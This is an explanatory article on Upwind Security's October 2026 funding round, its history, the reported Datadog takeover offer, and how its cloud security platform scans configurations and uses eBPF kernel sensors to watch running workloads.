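# Upwind Security's $400 million funding round at a $3.8 billion valuation

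## Upwind and its October 2026 announcement

Upwind Security is a private company that sells software for protecting cloud computer systems, including the AI applications and agents that run on them. On 28 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $400 million at a $3.8 billion valuation. The American venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners led the round, which usually means negotiating the price that the other investors accept. All of Upwind's existing investors took part, according to *Upwind secures $400 million to protect AI across endpoints, code, and cloud* (Pogorelec, 2026), as did one new firm, Canapi Ventures. The deal came nine months after a $250 million round at a $1.5 billion valuation, and days after a report that Upwind had refused a $4 billion takeover offer from the software company Datadog. Investors have now put about $830 million into Upwind, according to *Cloud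 security startup Upwind raises $400M at $3.8B valuation as revenue quadruples* (Riley, 2026).

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors on agreed terms. Private companies letter their rounds in order, and this was Upwind's Series C. The $3.8 billion valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price investors paid for their $400 million of shares. Upwind agreed on that figure with a small group of firms, all but one of which already owned part of the company. Its shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so there is no daily market price to test the valuation against.

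Upwind (2026) also announced in its press release that its revenue had quadrupled in 2026. *Upwind raises $400m at $3.8b valuation* (2026), an article in the Israeli business daily Globes, instead reports that annual recurring revenue (ARR) quadrupled. ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date, so it can change quite differently from revenue. For example, a customer that starts a $120,000-a-year subscription on 1 October adds $120,000 to ARR that day but only $30,000 to that calendar year's revenue.

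Upwind said it would spend the money on product development and "go-to-market expansion", plans that EconoTimes' *Upwind Secures $400 Million as Valuation Reaches $3.8 Billion* (2026) describes as engineering research and development and a larger sales and marketing operation. Amiram Shachar, the chief executive, is a little more specific about the engineering in a company blog post that Pogorelec quotes. He lists "AI Sensors for endpoints" (laptops and other devices that employees use), scanners for AI agents and for the "skills" that people add to them, and a rebuilt inventory graph, the product's map of what a customer is running. Upwind has also started a research programme, AI Labs for Cybersecurity. Upwind did not say in its press release how it would divide the $400 million between engineering and sales.

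### Spot and the four founders

Shachar founded Upwind in 2022 with three people he knew from Spot, his previous company, which helped customers spend less on cloud computing. Cloud companies sell their idle server capacity at a discount but may take it back when another customer needs it. Spot's software moved customers' programs between servers so that the programs could use this cheaper capacity and keep running. NetApp (2020), an American data storage and cloud services company, announced in June 2020 that it would buy Spot and completed the purchase that July.

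Nearly every article about Upwind says NetApp paid $450 million for Spot, but NetApp did not give a price when it announced the deal. The figure came from CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, which got it from one unnamed person with knowledge of the deal (NoCamels, 2020). *NetApp completes Spot.io acquisition for $450 million* (Orbach, 2020) repeated it in a sentence that attributes the announcement of the completion to NetApp, and the wording leaves unclear whether NetApp had also confirmed the price. The venture firm Greylock, which owns part of Upwind and interviewed Shachar, later used the same figure. It is probably about right, but it is still best described as a reported price.

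The fullest account of how Spot led to Upwind is also Greylock's. A partner of the firm sits on Upwind's board, and Greylock's *How Upwind Is Taking on Cybersecurity Giants* is an investor's admiring profile. The story in it is concrete all the same. After the sale, NetApp's security team ran its scanning tools over Spot's software and sent Shachar's engineers thousands of possible flaws and wrong settings to fix. Shachar recalls thinking that the work would leave no time for a single new feature for a year. When the engineers went through the list, many of the items turned out to matter less than the security team had supposed. Upwind's sales pitch grew out of that list. If a customer has 33,000 wrong settings, Shachar says, Upwind will find the five that threaten the business. (Those numbers illustrate the pitch. They are not a measured result.)

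The founders are Amiram Shachar, Liran Polak, Lavi Ferdman and Tal Zuri. The Times of Israel's *Israeli-founded cyber startup raises $250m, attains unicorn status at $1.5b valuation* (2026), The Jerusalem Post and CTech all give these names. The last two are not independent, since The Jerusalem Post took its list from Calcalist, CTech's parent. But Greylock, which is in a position to know, names the same people. Greylock and Globes' *Upwind Security raises $250m, becomes unicorn* spell Zuri's name "Tal Zur".

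Sources disagree about who founded Spot. The Times of Israel says the same four people founded both Spot and Upwind. NetApp credited only Shachar and Polak. Orbach added a third founder, Aaron Twizzer, who is not one of Upwind's four. Greylock says Ferdman joined at the very start and Zur was an early engineering hire. Only Riley's description of Shachar's partners as "former colleagues from Spot" fits every account.

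Accounts also differ on whether Upwind is Israeli or American, though they don't really contradict each other. The company has an American head office, Israeli founders and about half its staff in Israel (150 of about 300 employees in January 2026), and outlets emphasize whichever of these their readers care about. Globes calls it Israeli, while *Upwind Security*, a page on the recruitment site Built In, lists its headquarters as San Francisco. A Times of Israel article calls it a "Tel Aviv startup" in one paragraph and places its headquarters in San Francisco in another. Shachar, Polak and Ferdman met in Mamram, the Israeli army's computing unit. Upwind's careers page mentions offices in Tel Aviv, Belfast and Iceland but not San Francisco, and the company issued the October press release from New York.

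### A small shop in the cloud

Suppose five people sell tea online and own no servers. They rent computing from a cloud provider, a company that runs large data centres and rents out the machines in them by the hour or second. Upwind supports the clouds of four providers: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle.

The shop runs three programs: a catalogue, a payment program, and a small tool that shrinks product photographs. Each program, together with whatever it runs in, is a workload. The catalogue runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer with its own operating system. The payment program runs in a container, a package holding the program and the software libraries it needs. Containers use the operating system of the machine they run on, so they are light enough for the shop to start ten copies of the payment program in the week before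 Christmas and delete nine in January. The photograph tool is a serverless function. The provider runs its code whenever someone uploads a picture, and the shop doesn't have to manage a machine.

These programs send each other requests through APIs (application programming interfaces). An API is a fixed set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, such as "charge this card $18" or "where is parcel 4417?" The catalogue uses the payment program's API, and the payment program uses the card company's.

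Last spring the shop added an AI agent to answer customers' messages. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, an AI model reads the message, decides to look up the order, queries the courier and issues a refund, taking each step through an API. Unlike the payment program, which follows the same written steps every time, the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the shop's owners cannot list in advance everything it might do with the access they have given it.

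The provider and the shop share the job of keeping all this safe. The provider guards the buildings, maintains the physical machines and the network, and keeps each customer's virtual machines separate from those of others. The shop must protect its own code, the libraries inside its containers, its customers' data, its passwords, and settings such as whether strangers can open a storage folder. The division depends on the kind of workload. The shop must install operating system updates on its virtual machine, while the provider handles them for the serverless function. Another firm may well run the AI agent's underlying model, but the shop decides what the agent may touch. If the owners let it refund any sum to any account, the provider will not intervene. Upwind's product is for the shop's share of the work, though its actual customers are much larger than a tea shop.

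### Checking settings and watching programs

One way to do that half of the work is posture scanning, which periodically checks cloud settings, permissions and stored software for weaknesses. Say the tea shop's scan runs at midnight. It finds that a folder of customer addresses is open to the public, that the payment container holds an old library with a known vulnerability (a software flaw an attacker could use), and that the AI agent's account can read every order the shop has taken. These findings are useful, but the scan can't show whether the payment program ever loads the old library or whether somebody is currently breaking in through it.

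That requires runtime data, which is a record of the processes software starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes while it runs. The payment program normally connects to the shop's database and to the card company. At ten past three in the morning, it starts a command shell, a tool for typing instructions to the computer, and begins sending data to an address it has never contacted. The midnight scan ran before this happened, and the container may no longer exist by the next scan. SiliconANGLE's *Upwind reels in $300M for its automated cloud security platform* (2026) points out that developers add and remove workloads all the time. A nightly check can miss a workload that lasted an hour.

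Runtime data also help shorten the list the scan produced. If the payment program loads the old library and uses it to handle requests from the internet, the shop has a reachable exposure, a weakness that an attacker could get to in the running system. If the library only sits on the disk, the owners can fix it next month. Shachar's engineers had to do this sorting by hand at NetApp.

Watching also misses some risks. The open folder of addresses produces no suspicious activity until somebody opens it, and by then the addresses have been taken. A scan would have caught the problem before then. Watching from inside a workload also requires the customer to install software there, which Upwind calls a sensor, whereas a scanner can do much of its work from outside. A sensible company would want both scanning and watching.

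Upwind's public statements strongly emphasize monitoring live environments over periodic scanning. In the press release, the company describes its founding premise as attention to live environments "rather than relying primarily on periodic assessments and static snapshots". The Jerusalem Post reports that Upwind calls its approach "runtime-first", meaning that it prioritizes signals from running workloads. Upwind also sells scanning, and its homepage lists one group of products under "Security Posture" and another under "Realtime Protection". Its claim against competitors is therefore about which kind of evidence should determine what a security team fixes first. The suggestion that other products depend on snapshots is a sales claim about Upwind's rivals.

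The industry calls a product that combines several of these jobs a cloud-native application protection platform, or CNAPP. CTech credits the term to Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology. The tea shop's owners could use one CNAPP to find the open folder, flag the old library and the AI agent's permissions, and alert them to the payment program. Without it, they might have bought three or four products and compared the warnings by hand. Upwind belongs to this category, although since adding products for AI it has preferred to call itself a "Cloud & AI Security Platform".

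### The customers Upwind names

Upwind says that hundreds of organisations use its software, and its October press release names six: Siemens (a German industrial group), Roku (video streaming), Carvana (online used-car sales), Nubank (digital banking), Supabase (databases for software developers) and ClickUp (work-management software). Several of these names also appear in Riley's article and in Globes, but neither reports having checked them with the customers. Upwind's homepage shows the logos of others, including H&M, Patagonia and Check Point, which is itself a large cybersecurity company. None of these sources shows how much each customer buys, and a large firm might run Upwind across its entire cloud or in only one department.

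Statements from named customers are better evidence of use, and the press release has three, from security executives at Confluent, HedgeServ and Ping. Michael Cannizzo of HedgeServ says that Upwind showed his team "what is actually running, not just what a scan found", and that this changed which risks they spend time on. Russ Kirby of Ping says that setup took only days. Upwind chose whom to quote, so unhappy customers would not appear. But Greylock had already listed Ping Identity as a customer in its profile of Upwind, written not long after the company's $100 million round of December 2024, so Ping seems to have stayed.

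## How the round came together and the offer Upwind turned down

Shachar began looking for his next company a little more than two years after he sold Spot. Investors who remembered the sale offered him "a blank check", he says in a June 2026 Globes interview, *Upwind fills vacuum left by Google’s acquisition of Wiz*. He then met Gili Raanan of the venture firm Cyberstarts, the first investor in Wiz, a cloud security company that Google later bought for $32 billion. Five minutes into the meeting, Raanan told him they would probably end up working together, and Shachar went back to the other investors to say that the split of shares would change. Two basketball players also invested early. Shachar had met Omri Casspi on a tour of the Golden State Warriors' locker room, and Casspi brought in his former teammate Steph Curry.

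Raanan's role later became awkward because he sat on the boards of both Wiz and Upwind while they competed. When Globes asked about this, Shachar said that the market has room for several winners and that the companies were at different stages when Raanan came in.

Upwind raised about $80 million before its $100 million Series A in December 2024. This is the $180 million total that Techzine, a Dutch technology site, reported in July 2025, minus the Series A. Craft Ventures, David Sacks's investment firm, led the Series A, according to CTech's *Datadog in talks to acquire Upwind for $1 billion*. TCV and Alta Park Capital joined as new investors. Greylock, Cyberstarts, Leaders Fund, Cerca and Sheva, a fund that Casspi founded, invested again.

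Only estimates of Upwind's valuation in that round are available. CTech first reported about $900 million, and its later article *Cyber startup Upwind in talks to raise $250 million-plus* gave a range of $800 million to $900 million. CTech also described the $900 million as a 300% increase on the valuation in a September 2023 round. Read literally, that means the valuation quadrupled from $225 million, but people often write "300%" when they mean tripled, which would make the earlier valuation $300 million.

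The Series B followed on 26 January 2026. CTech had reported five days earlier that Upwind was negotiating at a valuation of $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Upwind raised $250 million at the top of that range, and Bessemer led the round. The Jerusalem Post identifies two new backers, Salesforce Ventures (the investment arm of the software company Salesforce) and Picture Capital, a firm that several cybersecurity entrepreneurs founded. Bessemer is not on CTech's list of Series A investors, so it probably bought its first shares in January too, although Globes called it a "veteran investor" in Upwind by September.

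Salesforce Ventures bought more shares in March, investing what CTech estimated as tens of millions of dollars at a $1.6 billion valuation. Globes' September article, *Upwind set to raise $300m at $3.8b valuation* (2026), seems to have used that valuation for the January round by mistake, since Upwind and Globes' own reports from January and October give $1.5 billion. Both valuations may reflect the same share price. If Upwind was worth $1.5 billion including January's money, selling another $50 million of shares at the same price would make it worth $1.55 billion, which rounds to $1.6 billion.

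| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | Early rounds | About $80 million | $225–300 million in September 2023 (estimate) | Not reported | $80 million |
| December 2024 | Series A | $100 million | $800–900 million (estimate) | Craft Ventures | $180 million |
| January 2026 | Series B | $250 million | $1.5 billion | Bessemer | $430 million |
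| October 2026 | Series C | $400 million | $3.8 billion | Bessemer | $830 million |

The $830 million total matches the new $400 million plus the $430 million raised earlier. SecurityWeek's *Upwind Raises $250 Million at $1.5 Billion Valuation* and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Bessemer on the Series B, both give the $430 million subtotal. The sum does not separately include Salesforce Ventures' purchase in March, so either the true total is some tens of millions of dollars higher, or Upwind counts that money in one of the lettered rounds.

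### From $300 million to $400 million

On 2 September, eight weeks before Upwind announced its Series C, Globes reported from unnamed sources that the company was about to complete a $300 million round at a $3.8 billion valuation. Globes said the company had not responded. CTech published the same figures that day. When Upwind announced the round on 28 October, the valuation was unchanged but the amount had risen to $400 million. Globes' *Upwind rejects $4b acquisition offer* (2026), from 22 October, gives both amounts, with Upwind completing a $300 million round in one paragraph and reports of a planned $400 million in a later one.

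Reporters also disagreed about who was leading the round. In September, Globes named only Bessemer. So did Bloomberg, according to Pulse 2.0's *Upwind Security Reportedly Raising $300 Million At $3.8 Billion Valuation*, which adds that later reports named TCV as a co-lead. Techzine's *Upwind raises $300M at a valuation of $3.8B* and SiliconANGLE were among those that named both firms. Both articles cite CTech for other details of the round, so the TCV claim may well have spread from one outlet. In its October release, Upwind said Bessemer led the round and listed TCV with the other returning investors. That should settle who formally led the finished round. TCV may still have had a larger role in the September plan, and nobody has publicly explained the change.

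Besides Bessemer, Upwind named eleven returning investors: Cyberstarts, Greylock, Craft Ventures, Leaders Fund, Salesforce Ventures, TCV, Alta Park Capital, Penny Jar Capital (which Curry backs), Cerca Partners, Swish Ventures (Casspi's second fund) and Picture Capital. All twelve appear in Latham & Watkins' account of the January round, which supports the claim that every existing investor came back. Sheva, Casspi's earlier fund, is on neither list.

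Upwind did not disclose how much Canapi Ventures, the only new investor, put in. Bessemer led the January round and led again nine months later at a valuation two and a half times as high, which also raised the value of the shares it already held. That gave it some reason to accept a high price, though it also had a reason to resist one because it was paying that price for the new shares. A new lead investor would have been a stronger test of the valuation, because it would have had no earlier stake to mark up.

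### What share of Upwind $400 million bought

A valuation can describe a company before new money arrives (pre-money) or after (post-money). If Upwind's $3.8 billion valuation is post-money, the company was worth $3.4 billion before the round. Suppose, with invented share counts, that Upwind had 340 million shares and sold 40 million new ones at $10 each. The sale would raise $400 million and bring the total to 380 million shares, worth $3.8 billion at that price. The new shares would make up 10.5% of the company.

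If the company instead started with 380 million shares, they would be worth $3.8 billion at $10 each before anyone invested. The 40 million new shares would bring the total to 420 million and the value to $4.2 billion, so the investors' $400 million would buy only 9.5% of the company. A reported valuation of $3.8 billion could describe either case.

Upwind did not say whether the $3.8 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. It is probably post-money, since companies usually quote the larger figure. EconoTimes wrote that Upwind "is valued at $3.8 billion after raising $400 million", which also suggests post-money, though the reporter may have been rewording the announcement.

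One detail points weakly the other way. If $3.8 billion was already the post-money figure in September, when the round stood at $300 million, Upwind was valued at $3.5 billion before the new money. Adding $100 million to the round while keeping the total at $3.8 billion lowers the pre-money valuation to $3.4 billion, which would have made each share about 3% cheaper. Fixing the pre-money valuation would have kept the share price the same. But the September figures came from unnamed sources and the numbers were rounded, so a difference this small proves little.

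The distinction also changes how much the January investors have gained. Dividing $3.8 billion by $1.5 billion suggests that $10 million of shares bought in January had become worth about $25 million. If both valuations are post-money, the $1.5 billion should instead be compared with $3.4 billion, because the $3.8 billion includes the $400 million that the October investors put in. The January shares would then be worth at most $22.7 million, and slightly less because Salesforce Ventures bought new shares in March.

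### Datadog's two approaches

Datadog sells software that monitors computer systems, which the industry calls observability. Customers use it to see in one place what their applications, servers, databases and networks are doing. Datadog trades on the Nasdaq, and Globes put its value at $100 billion in October, so buying Upwind would have cost it about 4% of that.

The tea shop's break-in shows why a monitoring company might want to buy a security company. A monitoring tool could have shown that the payment program had slowed down and was sending out more data than usual. A security tool would have had to determine whether this was a fault or a theft, which would have required information about the command shell. Both tools get much of their evidence from inside running software. A company that already collects it for its customers' engineers could sell a second product to their security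 teams. Datadog moved in this direction in 2021 when it bought Sqreen, which made software for protecting applications.

Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, discussed buying Datadog in late 2024 and during 2025, according to a report by the American technology news site The Information, relayed in *לפני סייברארק* ("Before CyberArk") (Hatoni, 2026). The talks failed, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy the identity security company CyberArk for $25 billion instead.

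In July 2025 CTech reported that Datadog was in talks to buy Upwind for an estimated $1 billion. Globes' *Datadog in advanced talks to buy Israeli co Upwind Security* put the price at up to $1 billion and reported that Datadog was expected to pay partly in its own shares. Techzine doubted CTech's report, complaining that CTech regularly publishes flimsy rumours and pointing to its story from the day before, based on "industry sources", about Palo Alto Networks buying the security company SentinelOne. No deal with Datadog followed. If CTech's $900 million estimate of the Series A valuation was right, a $1 billion sale would have given the newest investors a gain of about 11% after seven months. That is a poor return for a venture fund and may be one reason there was no deal.

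The second approach became public in October 2026. The Information reported in *Datadog Offered $4 Billion to Buy Cloud Security Startup ‘Upwind’* that Datadog had recently offered nearly $4 billion, citing one person with direct knowledge of the talks. It added that Upwind had dealt with other takeover attempts. Globes repeated the story on Thursday, 22 October, and rounded the offer up to $4 billion. CTech was sceptical this time and ran the headline "Did Datadog really offer $4 billion for Israeli cyber startup Upwind?"

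Six days later Globes went further, stating as fact that Datadog had been courting Upwind for months, that the offer was close to the round's valuation, and that the founders and investors had refused because they expected the company's value to keep rising. It named no source. The reporter may have had a second person confirming the offer, or may have added the motives to The Information's account. As Riley noted, Upwind didn't mention the offer in its announcement. Neither company appears to have commented publicly, and no report of a new bid has appeared since October.

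An approach of some kind is likely, because the two companies had a reported history and The Information's source claimed first-hand knowledge. The price is less certain. People on either side of a negotiation can have reasons to talk to a reporter, and news of a $4 billion bid would have been useful to anyone trying to close a funding round at $3.8 billion. The figure may still be accurate, but it comes from one anonymous person and is the only evidence of what an outsider would have paid for the whole company.

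### Why the offer and the valuation are hard to compare

Datadog's offer of just under $4 billion is best compared with Upwind's pre-money value, because a company that bought Upwind before the round closed wouldn't get the $400 million. The offer was up to 18% higher if the pre-money value was $3.4 billion, but at most about 5% higher if it was $3.8 billion.

The two prices also buy different things. In a takeover the buyer acquires every share, and founders, employees and investors are all paid for theirs. A funding round normally pays the company instead. Shachar and his colleagues own a slightly smaller part of a richer company, and they cannot spend a valuation. (Some rounds also let founders or staff sell a few of their own shares. Upwind mentioned nothing of the kind.)

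Venture investors also usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is normally a liquidation preference. If the company is sold, preferred shareholders can either take back their original investment before ordinary shareholders get anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional cut. Upwind has not published its terms, but under the standard ones, if the Series C investors owned about 10.5% and Upwind sold for $2 billion, their proportional cut would be about $211 million. They would instead take back their full $400 million, even though the company had sold for little more than half its $3.8 billion valuation, and everyone else would divide the remaining $1.6 billion.

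That protection is worth paying for, so the price of a preferred share overstates what an ordinary one is worth. The usual valuation method ignores this difference and multiplies the preferred price by the total number of shares. So ordinary shareholders would have had more to gain from Datadog's offer than the two headline numbers suggest, at least if it was in cash. The reported 2025 proposal included Datadog shares, whose price can fall before a deal closes, and nobody has reported the mix of cash and shares in the 2026 offer. A takeover can also collapse at the last minute, or require the founders to stay for several years to receive part of their payment.

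### Selling or staying independent

Shachar's own career is a good argument for selling. NetApp reportedly paid $450 million for Spot in 2020 and sold it to the software company Flexera for $100 million four years later, according to a CTech headline. Those who sold to NetApp did far better than if they had waited and sold at the later price, though Spot might have fared better on its own. Shachar also mentions Lacework, a cloud security company that investors once valued at $8 billion and that, in his words, "simply fell apart". He asked people who knew the company what had happened. Datadog would have paid nearly $4 billion, a very high price for a company whose annual recurring revenue Globes estimated at $80 million or more. After a single bad year, Upwind might never have received such an offer again.

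Upwind's recent history supports waiting to sell. A 1% shareholder in July 2025 would have received $10 million from a $1 billion sale. If January's $1.5 billion valuation was post-money, the new shares issued then would have reduced that stake to about 0.83%, which would have been worth about $33 million in a $4 billion sale. If Upwind did refuse the first approach, the shareholder's potential payout more than tripled in fifteen months.

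There are well-known precedents too. Fortune's *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble* recounts that Wiz sold for $32 billion months after turning down another large offer. Datadog itself reportedly refused more than $7 billion from the network equipment maker Cisco shortly before listing its shares in 2019, and is now worth about fourteen times that. But people tend to remember these successes and not the companies that refused an offer and then shrank, so the precedents show that holding out can pay but are little evidence of how often it does.

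The people making the decision could also take the risk more easily than most. A venture fund spreads its money over many companies and depends on a few very large successes, so Bessemer might prefer a modest chance of a $20 billion company to a certain gain of about two and a half times its January investment. Shachar had already made a fortune from Spot, and he didn't enjoy what came afterwards. He told Globes that when he was a vice president at NetApp, startup founders seemed to envy him for having sold, while he wished he were in their place. An employee with a mortgage and a few thousand share options might have preferred to sell.

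Raising money does not rule out a sale. In 2020 Shachar was negotiating a $100 million round for Spot when a NetApp vice president called to ask about buying the company. Shachar replied that Spot had decided to raise capital, and he had an offer within three weeks. He said that answer "acts as a catalyst." But the Series C has probably raised the price that the next bidder must pay for Upwind. If the $3.8 billion valuation includes the new money and the terms are standard, the Series C investors make no profit from a sale below that price, and large investors often negotiate a right to block a sale.

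## How Upwind reads what is running in a customer's cloud

A new customer first gives Upwind outside access to its cloud account. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the account's owner does this by creating a role, which is a set of permissions, and naming who may use it. The tea shop's owners would create a few roles for Upwind and install nothing. Upwind could then use the provider's interfaces to list the shop's machines, databases and storage folders and read their settings.

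Those roles are read-only, but searching disks for old software requires more access. Upwind's scanner makes a snapshot, which is a copy of a virtual machine's disk at one moment, and examines the copy. Upwind's *AWS CloudScanner SaaS Architecture* describes how this works for a company with many AWS accounts. The scanner enters through one account the customer chooses and reaches the others from there. It creates the snapshots, shares them with an AWS account that Upwind runs, scans them there and reports the results. Upwind says it deletes the copies immediately afterwards.

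Upwind's cloud temporarily holds a copy of the customer's disks. Customers can instead run the scanner in their own account. Upwind's *Amazon Web Services (AWS)* guide calls this option Outpost. It keeps the disk copies in the customer's account, but the customer pays AWS for the computing. Upwind's *Onboarding flow* instructions say customers can also let Upwind search their storage folders, databases and file systems for sensitive data.

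All of this is agentless scanning. A customer could stop here, but would miss events such as the tea shop's break-in.

### Installing the sensors

Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and moves containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine in the cluster is a node. By default, Upwind puts one sensor on every node. One is enough because all the containers on a node share its kernel, which the sensor monitors. On an ordinary virtual machine, the administrator installs the sensor by running Upwind's installation script.

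*How to Deploy the Upwind Sensor in 5 Minutes* (Lentricchia, 2025), a post on Upwind's blog, explains how to install the sensor on Kubernetes. The administrator creates credentials, adds Upwind's software repository, runs an install command and checks that everything has started. Five minutes is plausible for one cluster if the administrator already has permission, but installation takes much longer in a company where thirty teams own the clusters and each wants to test the sensor first. A summary of Upwind's case study on the software company People.ai reports more than 85% coverage after one day.

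Shachar told TechCrunch in January 2026 that early customers had hesitated to install software in their clouds. By default, only privileged users can load programs into the kernel, so customers have to trust an outside company's software with a great deal of power over their machines. An attacker who took over the sensor would gain that power. Lentricchia answers that the sensor can communicate with Upwind's servers only to fetch policies and send event data, and that it must prove its identity with a certificate before it connects.

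### Where an eBPF program attaches

To open a file or contact another computer, an ordinary program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, and the kernel carries it out. The intruder in the payment program therefore has to go through the kernel to start a shell, read a file and connect to a strange address. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) note in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that a flaw confined to a program's own memory may not be visible from the kernel, but what the attacker does next usually is.

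Companies used to watch the kernel with modules, pieces of code that become part of the kernel. A bug in a module can crash the whole machine, and each kernel version needs its own build. With eBPF, a sensor can load a small program into the running kernel and attach it to a chosen point. Whenever the kernel reaches that point, it runs the program, which records the details, and then continues. Houssel and colleagues compare four types of eBPF program by where they attach.

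| Type | Where it attaches | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Fixed markers in the kernel, including the start and end of system calls | Keeps working when the kernel changes | Copies a standard record every time it runs |
| Kprobe | The start or end of nearly any kernel function | Widest view | Interrupts the processor, and functions change between versions |
| Tracing | The start or end of a kernel function | Lowest cost per attachment | Functions change between versions |
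| LSM (Linux Security Modules) | Points where the kernel decides whether to allow an action | Harder to deceive | Sees only actions that need such a decision |

The last row matters because a malicious program can mislead a sensor that watches system calls. When a program asks to open a file, the file's name is in the program's memory. The program can supply a harmless name for the sensor to record, then replace it before the kernel reads it. The log then shows the harmless file when the program actually opened another, such as the password file. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 leave at least one piece of information exposed to this kind of swap. An LSM program runs after the kernel has made its own copy of the information, so changing the original no longer has any effect.

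### The verifier and the ring buffer

The kernel runs an eBPF program only after a component called the verifier has approved it. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes two steps. In the first, the verifier maps the routes through the program and rejects the program if it contains a loop or an unreachable instruction. This check guarantees that the program will finish and return control to the kernel. Houssel and colleagues describe a looser rule that allows loops with a fixed limit.

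In the second step, the verifier follows every possible path from the first instruction and simulates what each instruction does to the registers, the processor's small storage slots. At the start, register R1 holds a pointer, the memory address of information about the event. If the program copies R1 into R2, R2 also holds a valid pointer. If it adds R1 to itself, the result is just a number, and the verifier doesn't allow the program to use it as an address to read from.

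These checks make it unlikely that a mistake in the sensor's eBPF code will crash the tea shop's server, but they don't test whether the code records the right events. The verifier also never examines the ordinary software outside the kernel that makes up much of a sensor.

eBPF programs commonly pass records to ordinary software through a ring buffer, a fixed area of memory that the kernel side fills and the software empties. The eBPF program reserves space, writes a record such as "the payment program started a shell" and releases it for reading. If no space is left, the reservation fails immediately instead of waiting, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* page. The payment program therefore never has to wait for a slow sensor, but the sensor loses that event.

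Houssel and colleagues tested five open-source research systems that record system activity. The four that assembled events into a graph lost 90% to 100% of them in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, watched 81 system calls and lost no events, partly because it wrote them out as a plain stream instead of building a graph. The study did not include Upwind, but Upwind's product depends on a map of events, so a prospective customer has good reason to ask how many events the sensor drops on a busy machine.

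### What the watching costs

Lentricchia claims that the sensor uses less than 1% of a machine's processing capacity and under one gigabyte of memory. The post does not describe the machine or its workload, and independent measurements show that resource use varies greatly with the workload.

Houssel and colleagues ran three repetitive jobs on a 24-core Linux machine: accepting 50,000 web connections, writing 50,000 files, and starting a tiny program 50,000 times. They attached eBPF programs that recorded one kind of event in each job, and measured the extra processor time this took. The figures below include the time spent recording whether the kernel allowed the action.

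| Job | Tracing | Kprobe | LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web connections | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Writing files | 10.0% | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Starting programs | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

File operations are slow to monitor partly because the kernel has to work out a file's full path. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), a security check on opening files added 240 nanoseconds, or 18.2%, to each operation, and finding the path took about 70% of the added time. Monitoring too many places in the kernel also uses a lot of processor time. In *Waiting at the front door* (2026), a debugging tool that attached to every kernel function handling network packets had a processor overhead of more than 25%. At the low end, *eBPF-PATROL* (2025), a paper by the developers of a container security tool, reported an average slowdown below 2.5%.

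Upwind's 1% could be compatible with most of these results, because the percentages are of different totals. If a program uses a tenth of a machine's processor time and monitoring adds 8% to that, the monitoring uses 0.8% of the machine's processor time. When an eBPF program runs during a system call, Linux counts that time toward the program that made the call, so an administrator who looks up the sensor in a list of running processes will see only part of the time it uses. Running the busiest server with and without the sensor would give a better measurement.

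Each Kubernetes cluster also runs one of Upwind's coordinating programs. For clusters with more than 10,000 processor cores, Upwind's installation guide recommends three copies with eight cores each, a total of 24 cores, or less than 0.25% of the cluster's cores.

### From events to a map

A sensor on the tea shop's server can record that the payment program started a shell. The program's cloud account also has permission to delete the shop's backups, but that permission is recorded in the cloud provider's settings and isn't visible from the kernel, so Upwind has to combine the sensor's data with those settings.

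An AWS diagram shows that Upwind takes in events from its sensors, Kubernetes audit logs (which record requests to change or inspect the cluster), data from the cloud provider's interfaces, and data from the customer's system for building and releasing software. Cohen (2023) writes in *Launching Upwind's Runtime Vulnerability Management* that Upwind builds a baseline of each environment's normal behaviour. For example, a connection to an unknown address at three in the morning would fall outside the baseline of a payment program that normally connects to the card company.

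Upwind uses this information to build a map, which it says shows a customer's running workloads and AI agents, along with their owners, their connections and the data they can access. On the tea shop's map, lines would run from the internet to the catalogue, from the catalogue to the payment program, and from the payment program to the card company. An administrator could start at the folder of customer addresses and trace the lines back to everything with access to it. Permissions and actual traffic are different kinds of line, so an administrator can compare them. If the photograph tool has had permission to read customer orders for a year and has never done so, the owners can safely remove that permission.

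SiliconANGLE reported in September that Upwind refreshes the map every 30 seconds. That figure probably comes from Upwind, and it can't apply equally to everything on the map. A sensor can report a new connection almost immediately, but a finding from a disk snapshot is as old as the snapshot. A container that runs for ten seconds could start and stop between two refreshes, though a sensor on its node would still have recorded what it did.

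### Cutting down a list of 1,000 vulnerabilities

Suppose the tea shop has grown, and its nightly scan now lists 1,000 vulnerabilities. Most are in libraries that arrived inside container packages and that nobody at the shop chose. Its two engineers can fix perhaps fifteen a week. Ashur (2023), in *Filter Out the Noise And Focus on the Vulnerabilities that Actually Matter*, gives the questions that Upwind's customers can use as filters, including whether a program has loaded the vulnerable package into memory, whether the internet can reach it, and whether it has access to sensitive data. With invented numbers, the filtering might go like this:

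| Filter | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the scan found | – | 1,000 |
| A running program has loaded the code | 750 | 250 |
| The workload is reachable from the internet | 190 | 60 |
| The workload can touch customers' data | 48 | 12 |

The engineers can deal with twelve vulnerabilities this week. Without the filters, they would probably have sorted the list by severity score and might have spent the week on serious flaws in code that never runs.

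But one of the 750 vulnerabilities is in a library for reading PDF files. On the last day of each month, a program uses the library to open invoices that suppliers have uploaded. The owners install the sensor on 3 June and look at the list on 10 June. No program has loaded the library that week, so the vulnerability is at the bottom. On 12 June a criminal posing as a supplier uploads an invoice that exploits the vulnerability, and on 30 June the program opens it. The sensor then records that the library is in use, and the vulnerability moves up the list as the attack is happening.

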